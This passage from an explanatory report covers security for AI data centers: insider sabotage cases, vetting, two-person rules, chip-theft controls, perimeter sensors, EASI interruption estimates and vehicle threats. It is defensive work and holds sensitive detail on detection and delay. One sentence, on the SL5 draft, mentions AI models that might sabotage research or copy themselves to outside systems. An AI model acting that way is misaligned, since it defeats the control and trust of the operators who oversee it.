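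An unsolved case at the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium was far more expensive. On August 5, 2014, someone in the non-nuclear part of the plant opened a valve by hand that is meant to drain the steam turbine's lubricating oil into an emergency tank during a fire. About 65,000 liters ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The turbine seized, and the plant shut down automatically.

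AFP's *Drone spotted over Belgium nuclear plant* (2014) reported that the repair cost €30 million and that the reactor restarted after four and a half months. The shutdown probably cost more than the repair. Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) reported that the operator, Electrabel, could lose €40 million a month in income, which would come to about €180 million over the whole shutdown.

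Belgian regulators suspected a worker within days, as World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reported. After a seven-year inquiry, investigators agreed that an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area had opened the valve. They never identified the person because no camera covered the valve, the badge system was poor, and the one witness could describe only an unknown white man in dark clothing and glasses, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. Investigators also found locks full of glue and pumps that someone had shut down, which may have been earlier signs.

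Belgium's regulator then required workers at all the country's nuclear plants to enter certain areas only in pairs, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. Electrabel says in *Doel 4* that it also installed many more cameras, put extra locks on major equipment and closed some areas to staff.

Both saboteurs used a safety device. Emergency switches and drain valves have to work quickly, so an operator can't lock them away. The operator can fit them with alarmed covers, point a camera at them and limit who may be near them alone. It can also prepare to recover. Cal-ISO was back within hours because nothing had broken, while Doel depended on one huge turbine that had to go to Germany for repair. In a data center, a training job can restart from its last checkpoint after a sudden loss of power, but a ruined transformer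 could take longer to replace than the Doel turbine took to repair.

### Why colleagues and managers miss the signs

Insider attacks rarely come without warning. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in critical infrastructure, in which 97% of the attackers had already worried supervisors or coworkers with their behavior. The attack followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute, in 92% of cases. These figures describe only people who went on to attack. Most employees who quarrel with a manager never sabotage anything, so a quarrel is a reason to talk to the person and review their access, but it doesn't prove they are planning an attack.

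The most detailed example in Bunn and Sagan's guide is Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years. Nobody removed him, for reasons that are familiar in any large organization:

- The procedure for removing an officer was slow and unpleasant for whoever started it, and the Army needed psychiatrists.
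- Detailed personnel files stayed at each post, and the Army destroyed them when an officer moved on. The reports that followed him were all positive.
- He was about to transfer, so his superiors could leave the problem to the next base.
- Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination.
- Two offices of a counterterrorism task force each believed that the other was monitoring his emails.

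Responsibility is even more divided at data centers, where a building may have a landlord, a tenant, a guard company and dozens of contractors, each with its own personnel files. At Cal-ISO, the contractor did pass the warning to the client, but the client did not act on all of it.

Loyalty can also keep coworkers from reporting warning signs to managers. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported it, though the rules required them to. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He is not known to have harmed any of the plants.

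Bunn and Sagan argue that employers can cheaply reduce resentment through complaint procedures that lead to action, recognition for good work, and steps against bullying bosses. *Seven science-based commandments for understanding and countering insider threats* draws on 35 years of research, much of it at a US defense personnel center, and also argues for studying human behavior instead of relying on technology alone. These measures are hard to evaluate because nobody can count the attacks they prevent. But employees who trust their managers are also more likely to report a worrying colleague, so the measures help an operator even if few employees would turn malicious.

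### Vetting and least access

Vetting is the first control on employees. The employer confirms the person's identity and work history, looks for criminal convictions and, for sensitive posts, asks about debts and foreign contacts. This keeps out some people who have a record of theft or use false papers. It can't predict what someone will do after ten years in the job, and it can miss wrongdoing that has already begun. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed lie detector tests while he was spying for Moscow.

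The US government supplements background investigations with continuous vetting, which routinely checks for new information about people already in their jobs. The government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* also says that agencies may let people start work before the full investigation is complete. Data center builders face similar pressure to let people start early when hundreds of workers arrive at once. They can reduce the risk by keeping newcomers away from live equipment until the checks are done.

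Contractors are harder to vet because another company hires them. A prosecutor told the court that Denison had a history of drug abuse and mental illness, and Cal-ISO said it had not known this. Contracts should therefore set out what their employer must check and when it must tell the site about a problem.

Least access limits the damage when vetting fails. Each badge opens only the rooms that its holder's current job requires, and only during working hours. An electrician's badge might open one switchgear room from Tuesday to Thursday and then expire with the work order. Mobley had unescorted access to the nuclear plants but not to their vital areas, so that limit worked even though nobody had noticed anything wrong with him. Permissions have to be kept up to date, because people who change jobs tend to keep their old ones when they gain new ones.

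### Escorts, vestibules and pairs

Visitors and repair crews often need to enter rooms they aren't cleared for, so an escort stays with them and watches. This works best if the escort understands the job well enough to notice when a technician opens the wrong panel. One escort can't watch six people in different aisles, so sites also need to limit the size of each group.

An access control vestibule is a small space between two interlocked doors that lets through one verified person at a time. The person presents a badge at the outer door, steps inside and waits for the door to lock. Sensors check that only one person is there. The person then gives a second proof of identity, such as a fingerprint, and the inner door opens. If the sensors detect two people, the inner door stays shut and a guard comes to check.

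Vestibules stop tailgating, in which someone follows an authorized person through a door, and make borrowed badges much less useful. They also produce an accurate list of who is in the room, which investigators need after an incident. They do not stop a person whose authorization is valid, or who is still on the access list by mistake. Server racks do not fit through them, so the route for equipment needs its own guards and records. The room also needs emergency exits with alarms so that everyone can get out in a fire.

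Two-person integrity addresses the risk that a trusted person turns malicious. Suppose each employee independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being compromised. The chance that both people in a randomly chosen pair are compromised is then 1 in 1,000,000. This is the best case, because it assumes that one person being compromised doesn't make the other more likely to be.

Conspirators recruit each other or ask for the same shift, so they are not paired at random. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, conspiracies made up about 10% of insider crimes. If, for illustration, 1 in 1,000 employees were compromised and each had a 10% chance of working with a compromised partner, the risk per pair would be 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the risk under random pairing. Yet when researchers surveyed nuclear security experts, none considered a group of insiders a highly credible threat. Two bodyguards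 acted together to kill the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984, and the Northern Bank's managers acted together under duress.

Operators can make collusion harder by assigning partners themselves, changing the pairs often and choosing the two people from different teams or employers. Even an honest partner cannot stop someone from pressing a power-off button, which takes only a second, but most people would hesitate to do it in front of a witness. Copying data or removing chips takes longer and gives the partner a chance to intervene.

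### Exit searches and chip inventories

AI servers are now worth stealing in small numbers. Prosecutors in a smuggling case describe one transaction in which a dealer ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Experts estimate that thieves took more than $100 million worth of AI data center components between June and October 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*).

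Some of this equipment is stolen before it reaches a data hall. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* puts the losses in the hundreds of millions and says that thieves hack accounts, fake GPS signals and send the hardware to China. They may not need an insider, but anyone who knows what a truck carries and when it will arrive could help them, so delivery schedules should be protected as carefully as floor plans.

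Operators can search bags and screen people at the exit, and check everything that leaves against a work order. They should record the serial number of every chip and drive on arrival, installation, removal and disposal. Failed drives may still hold data, so two people should destroy them on site.

Insiders can defeat a simple equipment count by leaving substitutes in place. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people at the server maker Super Micro with illegally diverting at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that they are accused of using fake equipment to mislead a US inspector. Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs* describes a smaller scheme, in which a supervisor allegedly took processors, memory and hard drives from government PCs, replaced them with inferior parts and sold the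 originals online. The estimated damage was $105,800. Those were office computers, but a data center that checked only whether every machine was in place would miss the same substitution.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss the related problem of how one country could confirm where another's AI chips are. They suggest that inspectors count the chips in a data center and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Operators can do the same, and unlike an inspector, they can also query the chips' identities over the network to detect dummies, which can't respond or run a test calculation.

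GPUs in large clusters fail so often that a removed one would look like another routine failure. To tell the difference, the operator has to match each failure to a repair record and each repair to a returned part. Seals on cabinets help only a little. In a study of 120 types of seals, testers could defeat every type without being detected by the usual inspections.

### Monitoring and the removal of access

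Monitoring systems look for behavior that differs from a person's normal work, such as a badge used at 3 a.m. or a login from a room the person never entered. Because malicious insiders are rare, most alarms are false, as with the screening of angry posts. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of them malicious, and its monitor catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (all illustrative figures). It will raise about 22 alarms, of which about two are real:

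- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 correct alarms
- 1,998 × 0.01 = about 20 false ones

More than nine in ten flagged employees would be innocent, and there would still be a 19% chance that the monitor had missed at least one of the two malicious ones. An alarm like this justifies only a discreet second look. If that second look cleared 90% of the innocent people and kept 90% of the malicious ones, about two innocent people and 1.6 malicious ones would remain on average, which is few enough to investigate properly. The second look has to use different evidence, because a reviewer who only rereads the same badge log will repeat the monitor's mistakes.

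Too many false alarms also wear down the people who answer them. In 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee and hammered on the wall of a uranium storage building. They had set off several sensors, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking alarms had not worked for months, and the guards had apparently grown tired of looking. Those intruders were outsiders, but a team that reviews alarms about colleagues can tire in the same way, and it also has the discomfort of suspecting people it knows.

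The last control applies when someone leaves or falls under suspicion. The Software Engineering Institute, a research center at Carnegie Mellon University, has long recommended removing computer access after a dismissal. Denison's case shows that access by badge, handprint and key must end at the same time, preferably before the person is told. This is easy if one system controls all three, but hard if the contractor, the landlord and the guard desk each keep their own list. Regularly comparing those lists with the payroll catches access that people forgot to remove. If a site did this only once a month, a departed worker's overlooked badge would keep working for about two weeks on average.

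### The SL5 Standard

The most demanding published plan for AI sites, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), applies all of these controls. It sets out what a company would need to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale. Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft by the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that consulted former government officials and security staff from AI companies. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, says current best practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5.

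The draft divides buildings into Red Zones, which contain every computer and workstation with a network path to protected models or secrets, and Black Zones, which have no such path. Red Zones follow US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Their walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with soundproofing, radio shielding and, wherever fire codes allow, no windows. Wireless devices are forbidden, and every entrance has an access control vestibule. The network inside is not connected to outside networks.

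Within the Red Zones, machines that handle model weights sit in more restricted areas called Weight Enclaves. Hardware there limits how fast data can leave, even if an insider gets past the software. One terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to pass through a link limited to one megabit per second, though the draft does not specify the actual limit. A slow link makes it harder to copy the weights to a memory card outside the enclave, which guards at the exit are much less likely to find than a server.

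Every position gets one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5:

| Level | Position | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary company access | Disclosure form, nondisclosure agreement, periodic criminal checks, new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Somewhat more sensitive access | Similar agreement and checks |
| SenL-3 | More sensitive access | Also reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
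| SenL-4 | Highly sensitive access | Also interviews with the person and with references, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of model weights | Also intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving, new screening every 13 months |

Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the site logs everything they do. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. The draft also repeats advice from the US standards agency NIST to rotate these duties, which makes collusion harder.

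Rotation is less effective when the pool of custodians is small. Suppose a site has 20 custodians, two of whom work for the same foreign state, and pairs all 20 at random for each shift. The two would have a 1-in-19 chance of working together on any one shift, and about a two-in-three chance of doing so at least once in 20 shifts. Adding custodians would lower those odds, but it would also increase the number of people who can enter with only one colleague. Requiring approval from a third person in another city would probably help more.

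Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough. They call their levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, and say that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers to defend against states. A company can call references and search court records, but it can't look up what an intelligence agency knows about a foreign service's recruits. Their draft assumes an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion, and a state could offer one custodian a $10 million bribe with 1% of that. A proposal published by the Institute for Progress would have the US run a national program to reach SL5 that includes personnel and facility security.

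Under the draft, each company's own security chief would certify its Red Zones, but the task force is unsure how much assurance this would give compared with government certification. The task force also hasn't decided how to screen foreign citizens and staff in offices abroad. The draft describes AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems as a distinct kind of insider, but it doesn't yet include specific measures against them.

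### Privacy, trust and speed

The wages are small compared with the $3 billion of hardware in the earlier example. Keeping two custodians in one hall around the clock takes 17,520 working hours a year, or about ten people at 1,800 hours each. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs 16 hands-on repairs a day, and each requires an extra person for an hour at $100, that adds about $580,000 a year.

Delay is a larger problem. A technician who waits an hour for an escort leaves a machine idle, and a researcher who can't bring a laptop or phone into the room works more slowly every day. When rules get in the way, people work around them. Bunn and Sagan quote an estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organization are pointless or harmful, and they advise managers to find and abolish them. Emergencies need separate rules, because requiring two approvals to stop a failing pump might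 cause the damage the requirement was meant to prevent.

The loss of privacy is harder to measure in money. A monitoring program may combine badge records, computer activity and personnel files, and according to the NIST text in the SL5 draft, using personnel files this way raises significant privacy concerns. The task force lists California and Illinois as states whose laws may restrict the monitoring it wants. Suspicion can also seriously harm innocent people. Prosecutors accused Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, of stealing weapons designs for China. They never proved it, and the judge apologized to him for his treatment. Employees who expect to be treated like that may stop reporting their own mistakes, and resentment is one of the better-documented causes of sabotage.

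These burdens are easiest to justify for the few people who, acting alone, could copy model weights or shut down a data hall. But the SL5 draft asks staff at all five access levels, including those with only ordinary company access, to complete a disclosure form modeled on the US government's security clearance form, which covers matters such as finances, foreign contacts and drug use. For an accountant who never enters a data hall, that is a serious intrusion for little gain in security. The company would also hold files on every employee's debts and weaknesses, and a foreign intelligence service would want to steal them.

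## Perimeters: fences, sensors and response forces

To reach a data hall, an outsider on foot has to cross the grounds and get through a fence, an outer wall and several inner doors. Someone with tools can eventually get through any of these barriers, so those that remain after the first alarm have to delay the intruder for longer than guards or police take to arrive.

### From the property line to the data hall

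Data center operators rarely publish how long their defenses would delay an intruder. *Path Analysis* (2011) gives figures for a saboteur at a hypothetical nuclear site whose layout is similar to a data center's. It is a training exercise from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear security.

| Step | Delay | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Climb the outer wall | 10 seconds | 1% |
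| Cross the outer grounds | 124 seconds | 1% |
| Climb the inner fence | 10 seconds | 1% |
| Cross the open ground to the building | 12 seconds | 80% |
| Break through the vehicle doors | 60 seconds | 80% |
| Cross the building | 14 seconds | 1% |
| Break through an inner door | 45 seconds | 95% |
| Reach the target and complete the sabotage | 45 seconds | 100% |

The two climbs take only 20 of the attack's 320 seconds. A fence keeps out people who would otherwise wander in and is a convenient place to mount sensors, but it barely slows a determined intruder. Crossing the outer grounds takes two minutes, but at this site that delay does little to help the defenders because the intruder has only a 1% chance of setting off an alarm there.

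Most of the useful delay comes from the building. The exercise allows 195 seconds for breaking through the wall of a storage vault, more than four times as long as for the inner door. An intruder will choose the door, so a data hall with thick walls also needs doors, ducts and cable openings that resist entry for about as long. Magnetic switches can detect an opened door, and infrared or microwave detectors can cover rooms that should be empty. Motion detectors are less useful in corridors where technicians work all night, so the operator depends more on badge readers, cameras and access control vestibules there.

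### What the sensors detect

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides perimeter sensors into planar and volumetric types. A planar sensor detects someone who touches or crosses a surface, such as a fence. A volumetric sensor detects movement anywhere in a block of space whose edges an intruder can't see.

Fence-mounted sensors detect intrusions only in the plane of the fence. Many consist of an optical fiber attached to the fence, and vibration changes the light that scatters back along it. The timing of the returning light shows where the disturbance is. The *Architectural and Engineering Specification* (2021) from Senstar, a manufacturer, requires the cable to detect and locate anyone who cuts, climbs or lifts the fence. Wind and passing trucks also shake fences, so software has to distinguish those vibrations from an intruder's. *DUPLE* (2025), a study of such software, warns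 that a model trained on one fence may encounter different background noise and mechanical behavior on another, so each site needs its own tests.

Buried sensors work without a fence, and an intruder can't see them. An optical fiber in the soil can pick up footsteps, and in the field trial of *SagnacAssisted Enhanced OTDR for Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (2026), a fiber recorded digging by hand and by machine. Detecting digging is useful to a data center because its power and network cables also run underground. Another type of buried sensor uses a pair of coaxial cables that leak a weak radio field above the ground. A person walking through the field disturbs it, but running water and nearby metal can too.

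Microwave sensors send a beam along a strip of ground from a transmitter to a receiver, and movement in the strip changes the signal. Bowen, Sohinki and Potter (2017), in *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems*, recommend placing them no more than 120 meters apart. Neighboring beams should overlap, by up to 10 meters in some models, because each beam has blind spots close to its own antennas. The ground has to be flat and well drained, and if there are two fences, they should stand at least 6 meters apart. A rabbit, wind ripples on a puddle or a loose fence panel may set off the alarm, but a mouse normally will not. Testers drag a 30-centimeter aluminum ball through the beam to imitate a small person crawling, because the ball gives more consistent results than using a person.

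Thermal cameras form images from heat, so they work in the dark. Ordinary cameras need light but show more detail, such as whether a person is carrying tools. Software can detect movement with either type, but shadows, insects and a mast swaying in the wind can cause false detections.

Cameras also let guards see what set off another sensor. Bowen and colleagues do not count an alarm as detection until someone has assessed it, so if an operator takes a minute to find the right camera, guards have a minute less to stop the intruder.

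### Nuisance alarms and AI analysis

A nuisance alarm has a real but harmless cause, such as a deer or heavy rain. A false alarm comes from the equipment itself or has no known cause. NRC guidance recommends no more than one of each per day in every zone of up to 100 meters, according to *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026). A campus with a 4-kilometer perimeter, for example, would have 40 such zones, so even if it met that standard, its guards could face 80 alarms a day, or one every 18 minutes.

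The same guidance recommends that sensors have at least a 90% chance of detecting a person who weighs 35 kilograms or more, with 95% confidence. Detecting 30 out of 30 test intruders is enough to show this, because a sensor with a true detection rate of only 90% would detect all 30 about 4% of the time.

Making a sensor sensitive enough to catch a slow, careful intruder also makes it react more often to rain and grass. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) shows a radar screen from one light shower with about 100 nuisance alarms and one real alarm. No guard could find the real one in time, and guards who face this every week may stop looking, as they apparently did at Y-12.

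Sandia and a partner company developed Deliberate Motion Analytics to reduce nuisance alarms. The software combines radar, video and other sensors, and raises an alarm only when their signals form a track that moves purposefully toward the site. This helps it distinguish a person, who leaves a connected path, from rain, which produces scattered signals. Russell (2023) reports in *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)* that in a 2015 trial at a perimeter with two fences, radar and video produced more than 150,000 nuisance alarms in six months, and the software let through only one.

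A harder trial took place on rough desert ground outside a fence. *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video* (Russell, 2021) reports that radar produced 15,388 nuisance alarms and video 143,211 in 28 hours, and that the software filtered out all of them. The software also detected all 140 test intruders, who walked, ran or crawled. Russell cautioned that 28 hours was too short to establish a long-term alarm rate. On the shore of Lake Michigan, the software filtered out alarms from waves and weather, but wildlife still caused too many alarms and the radar was too slow to detect runners reliably.

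These results are impressive, but Sandia was testing its own software, and the test intruders used ordinary movements. The NRC asked for tests by people who would deliberately try to deceive the software. *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) scheduled those tests to finish in June 2026 and a commercial version for September 2028. Sandia expected to classify any weaknesses, so the public may never learn the details. Russell also estimates that the system would make a perimeter 40% cheaper, mainly by removing the inner fence, lights and trenches, which would leave the owner more dependent on the software.

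Evidence for AI that analyzes video alone is weaker. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) evaluates ready-made methods for finding unusual events in surveillance footage, and they did no better than chance on footage from a different dataset. When set to catch 90% of the abnormal frames, they raised a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour. At ten frames a second, an hour has 36,000 frames, so the methods flagged almost all of them. Detecting a person on an empty strip of gravel should be much easier than detecting any unusual event on a busy street. Still, a buyer should test a product on the site's own cameras, in bad weather, before relying on its benchmark score.

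Commercial users report smaller gains than Sandia does. SecurityInfoWatch's *Genesis Security Cuts False Alarms 62% Using Milestone Systems VMS, AI Analytics* (2026) describes a monitoring company in Puerto Rico that received more than 96,000 motion alerts a day from its customers' sites. A 62% cut would still leave about one alert every two seconds. The figure comes from the companies involved, and it doesn't show whether the software discarded any alerts about real intruders.

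### The probability of interruption

The probability of interruption is the chance that responders reach an attacker before the attack is complete. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, introduced a way to estimate it that was simple enough for a pocket calculator. For one sensor, the formula is:

P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(communication) × P(response in time)

The second term is the chance that the alarm reaches the responders. The third is the chance that they need less time to respond than the intruder needs to finish. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, treat both times as uncertain and assume that they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

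Suppose a sensor at a data center detects an intruder with probability 0.9, and the alarm gets through with probability 0.95. The intruder still faces four delays, averaging 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and guards take four minutes on average to respond. Each of these times has a standard deviation of 30% of its mean.

1. The remaining delay is 300 seconds and the response takes 240, so the guards have an average margin of 60 seconds.
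2. The standard deviations are 9, 18, 27 and 36 seconds for the delays and 72 for the response. The standard deviation of the margin is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 87 seconds.
3. The margin is therefore *z* = 60/87 = 0.69 standard deviations above zero. EASI approximates the chance that the guards arrive in time as e^(1.7*z*) / (1 + e^(1.7*z*)), which is 0.76.
4. The probability of interruption is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.76, or about 0.65.

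On average, the guards arrive a minute before the attacker finishes, but the attacker still succeeds more than a third of the time. If the guards take ten minutes to arrive instead of four, the probability that they interrupt the attack falls to about 0.05.

The table compares possible improvements to the site with the four-minute response.

| Change | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
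| Another 60-second barrier before the sensor | 0.65 |
| Communication improves from 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Detection improves from 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Another 60-second barrier after the sensor | 0.78 |
| Guards arrive one minute sooner | 0.81 |

A faster response helps most here, and an extra barrier helps almost as much. The barrier may be the better purchase because a stronger door is mostly a one-time cost, while staffing one more guard post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about $350,000 at an illustrative $40 an hour. An equally reliable sensor placed farther out would help as much as the barrier if it raised the alarm 60 seconds earlier.

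With a ten-minute response, better sensors would help very little, since even perfect detection and communication would raise the result only to 0.06. To get back to 0.65, the owner would have to add nearly eight minutes of delay or cut the response time back to about four minutes.

When a path has several sensors, EASI counts each later one only for the intruders that the earlier ones missed. Bennett and Sasser give an example in which an outdoor camera detects 30% of intruders and a sensor on the outer door detects 97%. The door sensor works only once the door is open, when 3.6 minutes of delay remain and the guards need four minutes to arrive, so the probability of interruption is only 0.35. It rises to 0.75 if the camera detects 80% of intruders, or to 0.91 if the guards arrive in two minutes. By the same formula, a door sensor that raised the alarm when the intruder began to breach the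 door would also give about 0.91, even if the guards still took four minutes.

The critical detection point is the last point on an intruder's path where an alarm still gives guards enough time to interrupt the attack. In Sandia's exercise, guards take 146 seconds to respond, the critical detection point is on the open ground outside the building, and the probability of interruption is 0.54. If the guards respond in 90 seconds, the point moves inward to the vehicle doors and the probability rises to 0.88. Adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 0.99.

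Adding a vibration sensor to the inner fence as the next step in the exercise leaves the probability at 0.99. If the site had added the sensor first, the probability would have risen from 0.54 to about 0.69, assuming for illustration that the sensor detects 80% of climbers. The value of each measure depends on what the site already has, so owners should recalculate after every change.

### Guards and police

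EASI counts an attack as interrupted when responders arrive, and Bennett and Sasser assume that they can at least hold the attackers until more help comes. To estimate the chance of stopping an attack, Sandia multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralization, which is the chance that the responders win. If that chance were an illustrative 50%, the site with a 0.65 probability of interruption would stop about a third of attacks.

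Unarmed guards can check alarms, lock doors, call the police and describe what is happening. That may be enough against trespassers and many thieves, who tend to run when someone finds them. If attackers have guns, unarmed guards should take shelter, so their arrival adds no protection. Armed guards can confront such attackers, but they need more training and supervision, expose the owner to liability if they shoot someone by mistake, and bring weapons onto the site that an insider could misuse. Police have legal powers and can call in reinforcements, but they come from farther away and have other emergencies.

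Distance is a serious problem for new training campuses in the countryside. Hammond, a managing director at the security firm Pinkerton, warned in January 2026 that isolated communities may lack adequate law enforcement and fire services. A sheriff's deputy 25 kilometers away, averaging 100 kilometers an hour, would need 15 minutes to arrive, plus the time to assess the alarm and make the call. With a 15-minute response, the illustrative data center's probability of interruption is about 0.02. The draft SL5 Standard sets alarm response times of 5 and 15 minutes, so it would require much longer delays than this building has.

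The owner of a rural data center can keep a response force on site, build much stronger rooms around the most valuable equipment, or accept that police will mostly investigate afterwards. Police who arrive late are more likely to stop thieves, who have to load the servers and drive away, perhaps on the only road to town, than saboteurs, who only have to break the equipment.

Goldenberg (2026) argues in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* that police chiefs and sheriffs need support from the industry to plan and train. Some of this support costs little. Officers who already have a site map, a way to open the gate and a named contact will not lose five minutes at the entrance. Joint drills at night would also let the owner use a measured response time in the calculation instead of an optimistic estimate.

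In Sheprak's *The Looming Threat Landscape for Data Centers*, the former police chief Brian Higgins says that some trespassers test response times, camera coverage or patrol patterns rather than try to get in. Guards should therefore log the incident even when an intruder runs away at the first alarm and nothing is missing.

### Substations, fuel and fiber vaults

Some equipment a data center depends on is outside its strongest barriers. Higgins says thieves take copper from substations and backup power equipment, and that vandals have damaged outdoor cables, cooling equipment and fuel tanks. High-voltage substations usually have a chain-link fence but rarely have guards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* (2015). The suspect in the Mesa bombing got inside a fenced substation, but an attacker with a rifle can shoot at the equipment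 from outside the fence.

Early on April 16, 2013, someone entered an underground vault near San Jose, California, and cut telephone cables. About half an hour later, attackers began shooting at the Metcalf substation from outside its fence. Power Magazine puts the first shots at 1:31 a.m. and the utility's emergency call at 1:41. The shooting lasted about 19 minutes and disabled 17 large transformers that supplied Silicon Valley. Bullets pierced the radiators, cooling oil leaked, and the transformers overheated. The attackers disappeared just before a police car arrived, according to a Wall Street Journal account repeated in TheBlaze's *How Has the Most Significant Incident of Domestic Terrorism* (2014). Damage exceeded $15 million, but the utility rerouted power and prevented a major blackout, according to ASIS International's *The Power of Physical Security* (2015).

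The fence added no delay because the attackers never had to cross it. Detection was also late. Police seem to have arrived about nine minutes after the call, so if someone had called at the first shot, they might have arrived halfway through the attack. If the utility had treated the earlier loss of its telephone lines as an alarm and sent a patrol, officers could have been there before the shooting started. A data center can treat the loss of its own fiber and alarm lines the same way, and a second communication route would let the alarm through even when one cable is cut.

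Other measures defend against gunfire. The Congressional Research Service lists opaque or hardened fences, protective walls, acoustic monitors and stronger cooling systems for transformers. A solid wall can stop bullets, whereas an opaque fence only hides the target. Owners can also put fuel tanks behind walls, fit alarms to the covers of fiber vaults and bring in network cables by widely separated routes.

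The owner of the data center often can't make these changes alone, because the substation may belong to the utility and the vault to a telecommunications company. After Metcalf, federal regulators approved a standard, CIP-014, that requires certain transmission companies to identify and protect their critical substations. The standard is meant to keep the wider grid reliable, so it may not cover a substation that mainly serves one campus. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) still called the security of the bulk power system a work in progress. A data center owner can instead require walls, cameras and alarm sharing in the power contract before construction begins.

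### Limits of the estimate

EASI evaluates one path at a time, which the planner chooses. If the front entrance scores 0.65 but the loading dock scores 0.30, an attacker who knows the site will use the dock, so the site's score is 0.30 or lower. Later software, such as Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, searches a diagram of the site for the path with the lowest probability of interruption. It can't find a path missing from the diagram, such as a duct that contractors left open.

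The delay times are also uncertain. In a Sandia study of delay, Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson criticize the usual practice of adding up task times because it largely ignores uncertainty, complexity and the loss of efficiency over a series of tasks. Intruders may take longer than the total if they tire, or less time if they have rehearsed on an identical door.

Insiders don't fit the calculation well, because they set off few alarms and can spread a theft over several weeks. Sicherhan's *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries* uses a different model for nuclear material, which estimates the chance that periodic checks such as inventories will reveal a theft after it happens. A data center could similarly estimate the chance that its next count of chips and drives will reveal a missing one, and how far the thief could get before then.

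## Gates, barriers and distance against vehicle attacks

An intruder on foot may need several minutes to get from the fence to a data hall. A truck at 80 kilometers an hour (50 mph) covers 100 meters in four and a half seconds, so guards have time to do little more than press a button. Protection against vehicles therefore depends mostly on what the owner has already built: the shape of the road, the strength of the barriers, and the distance between the building and the nearest place a truck can reach.

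### Four kinds of vehicle threat

Modest protection is often enough against accidental impacts, such as when a driver backs a delivery truck into a cooling unit or skids off an icy road, because the driver isn't trying to get through. According to the US Department of Defense's *Selection and Application of Vehicle Barriers* (UFC 4-022-02, 2009), a manual for military bases, ordinary highway guardrails can redirect vehicles that hit them at 25 degrees or less. Equipment beside a road still needs this protection, since a main transformer wrecked by accident takes as long to repair or replace as one wrecked by sabotage.

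In a ramming attack, the driver wants to break through and can choose the route and speed. Guardrails are unsuitable because the vehicle may hit them head-on. The owner needs crash-rated barriers, which have stopped a vehicle of a stated mass and speed within a stated distance in laboratory tests.

Drivers can also get in by deception, with false papers or a hijacked delivery truck, or by following an authorized vehicle through before the gate closes. Barrier strength doesn't matter in these cases because the vehicle never hits the barrier, so stopping these drivers depends on identity checks, searches and gate timing.

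A vehicle bomb can do damage without entering the site. The main protection is standoff distance, the distance kept between a possible explosion and the asset. Barriers help by keeping vehicles at that distance.

One attack can combine several of these. A driver might talk their way past the first guard, refuse a search and then accelerate toward the building with a bomb on board. An owner who buys strong barriers but has no plan for searching trucks is prepared for only part of such an attack.

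### The energy of an impact

A barrier has to absorb the vehicle's kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½*mv*²

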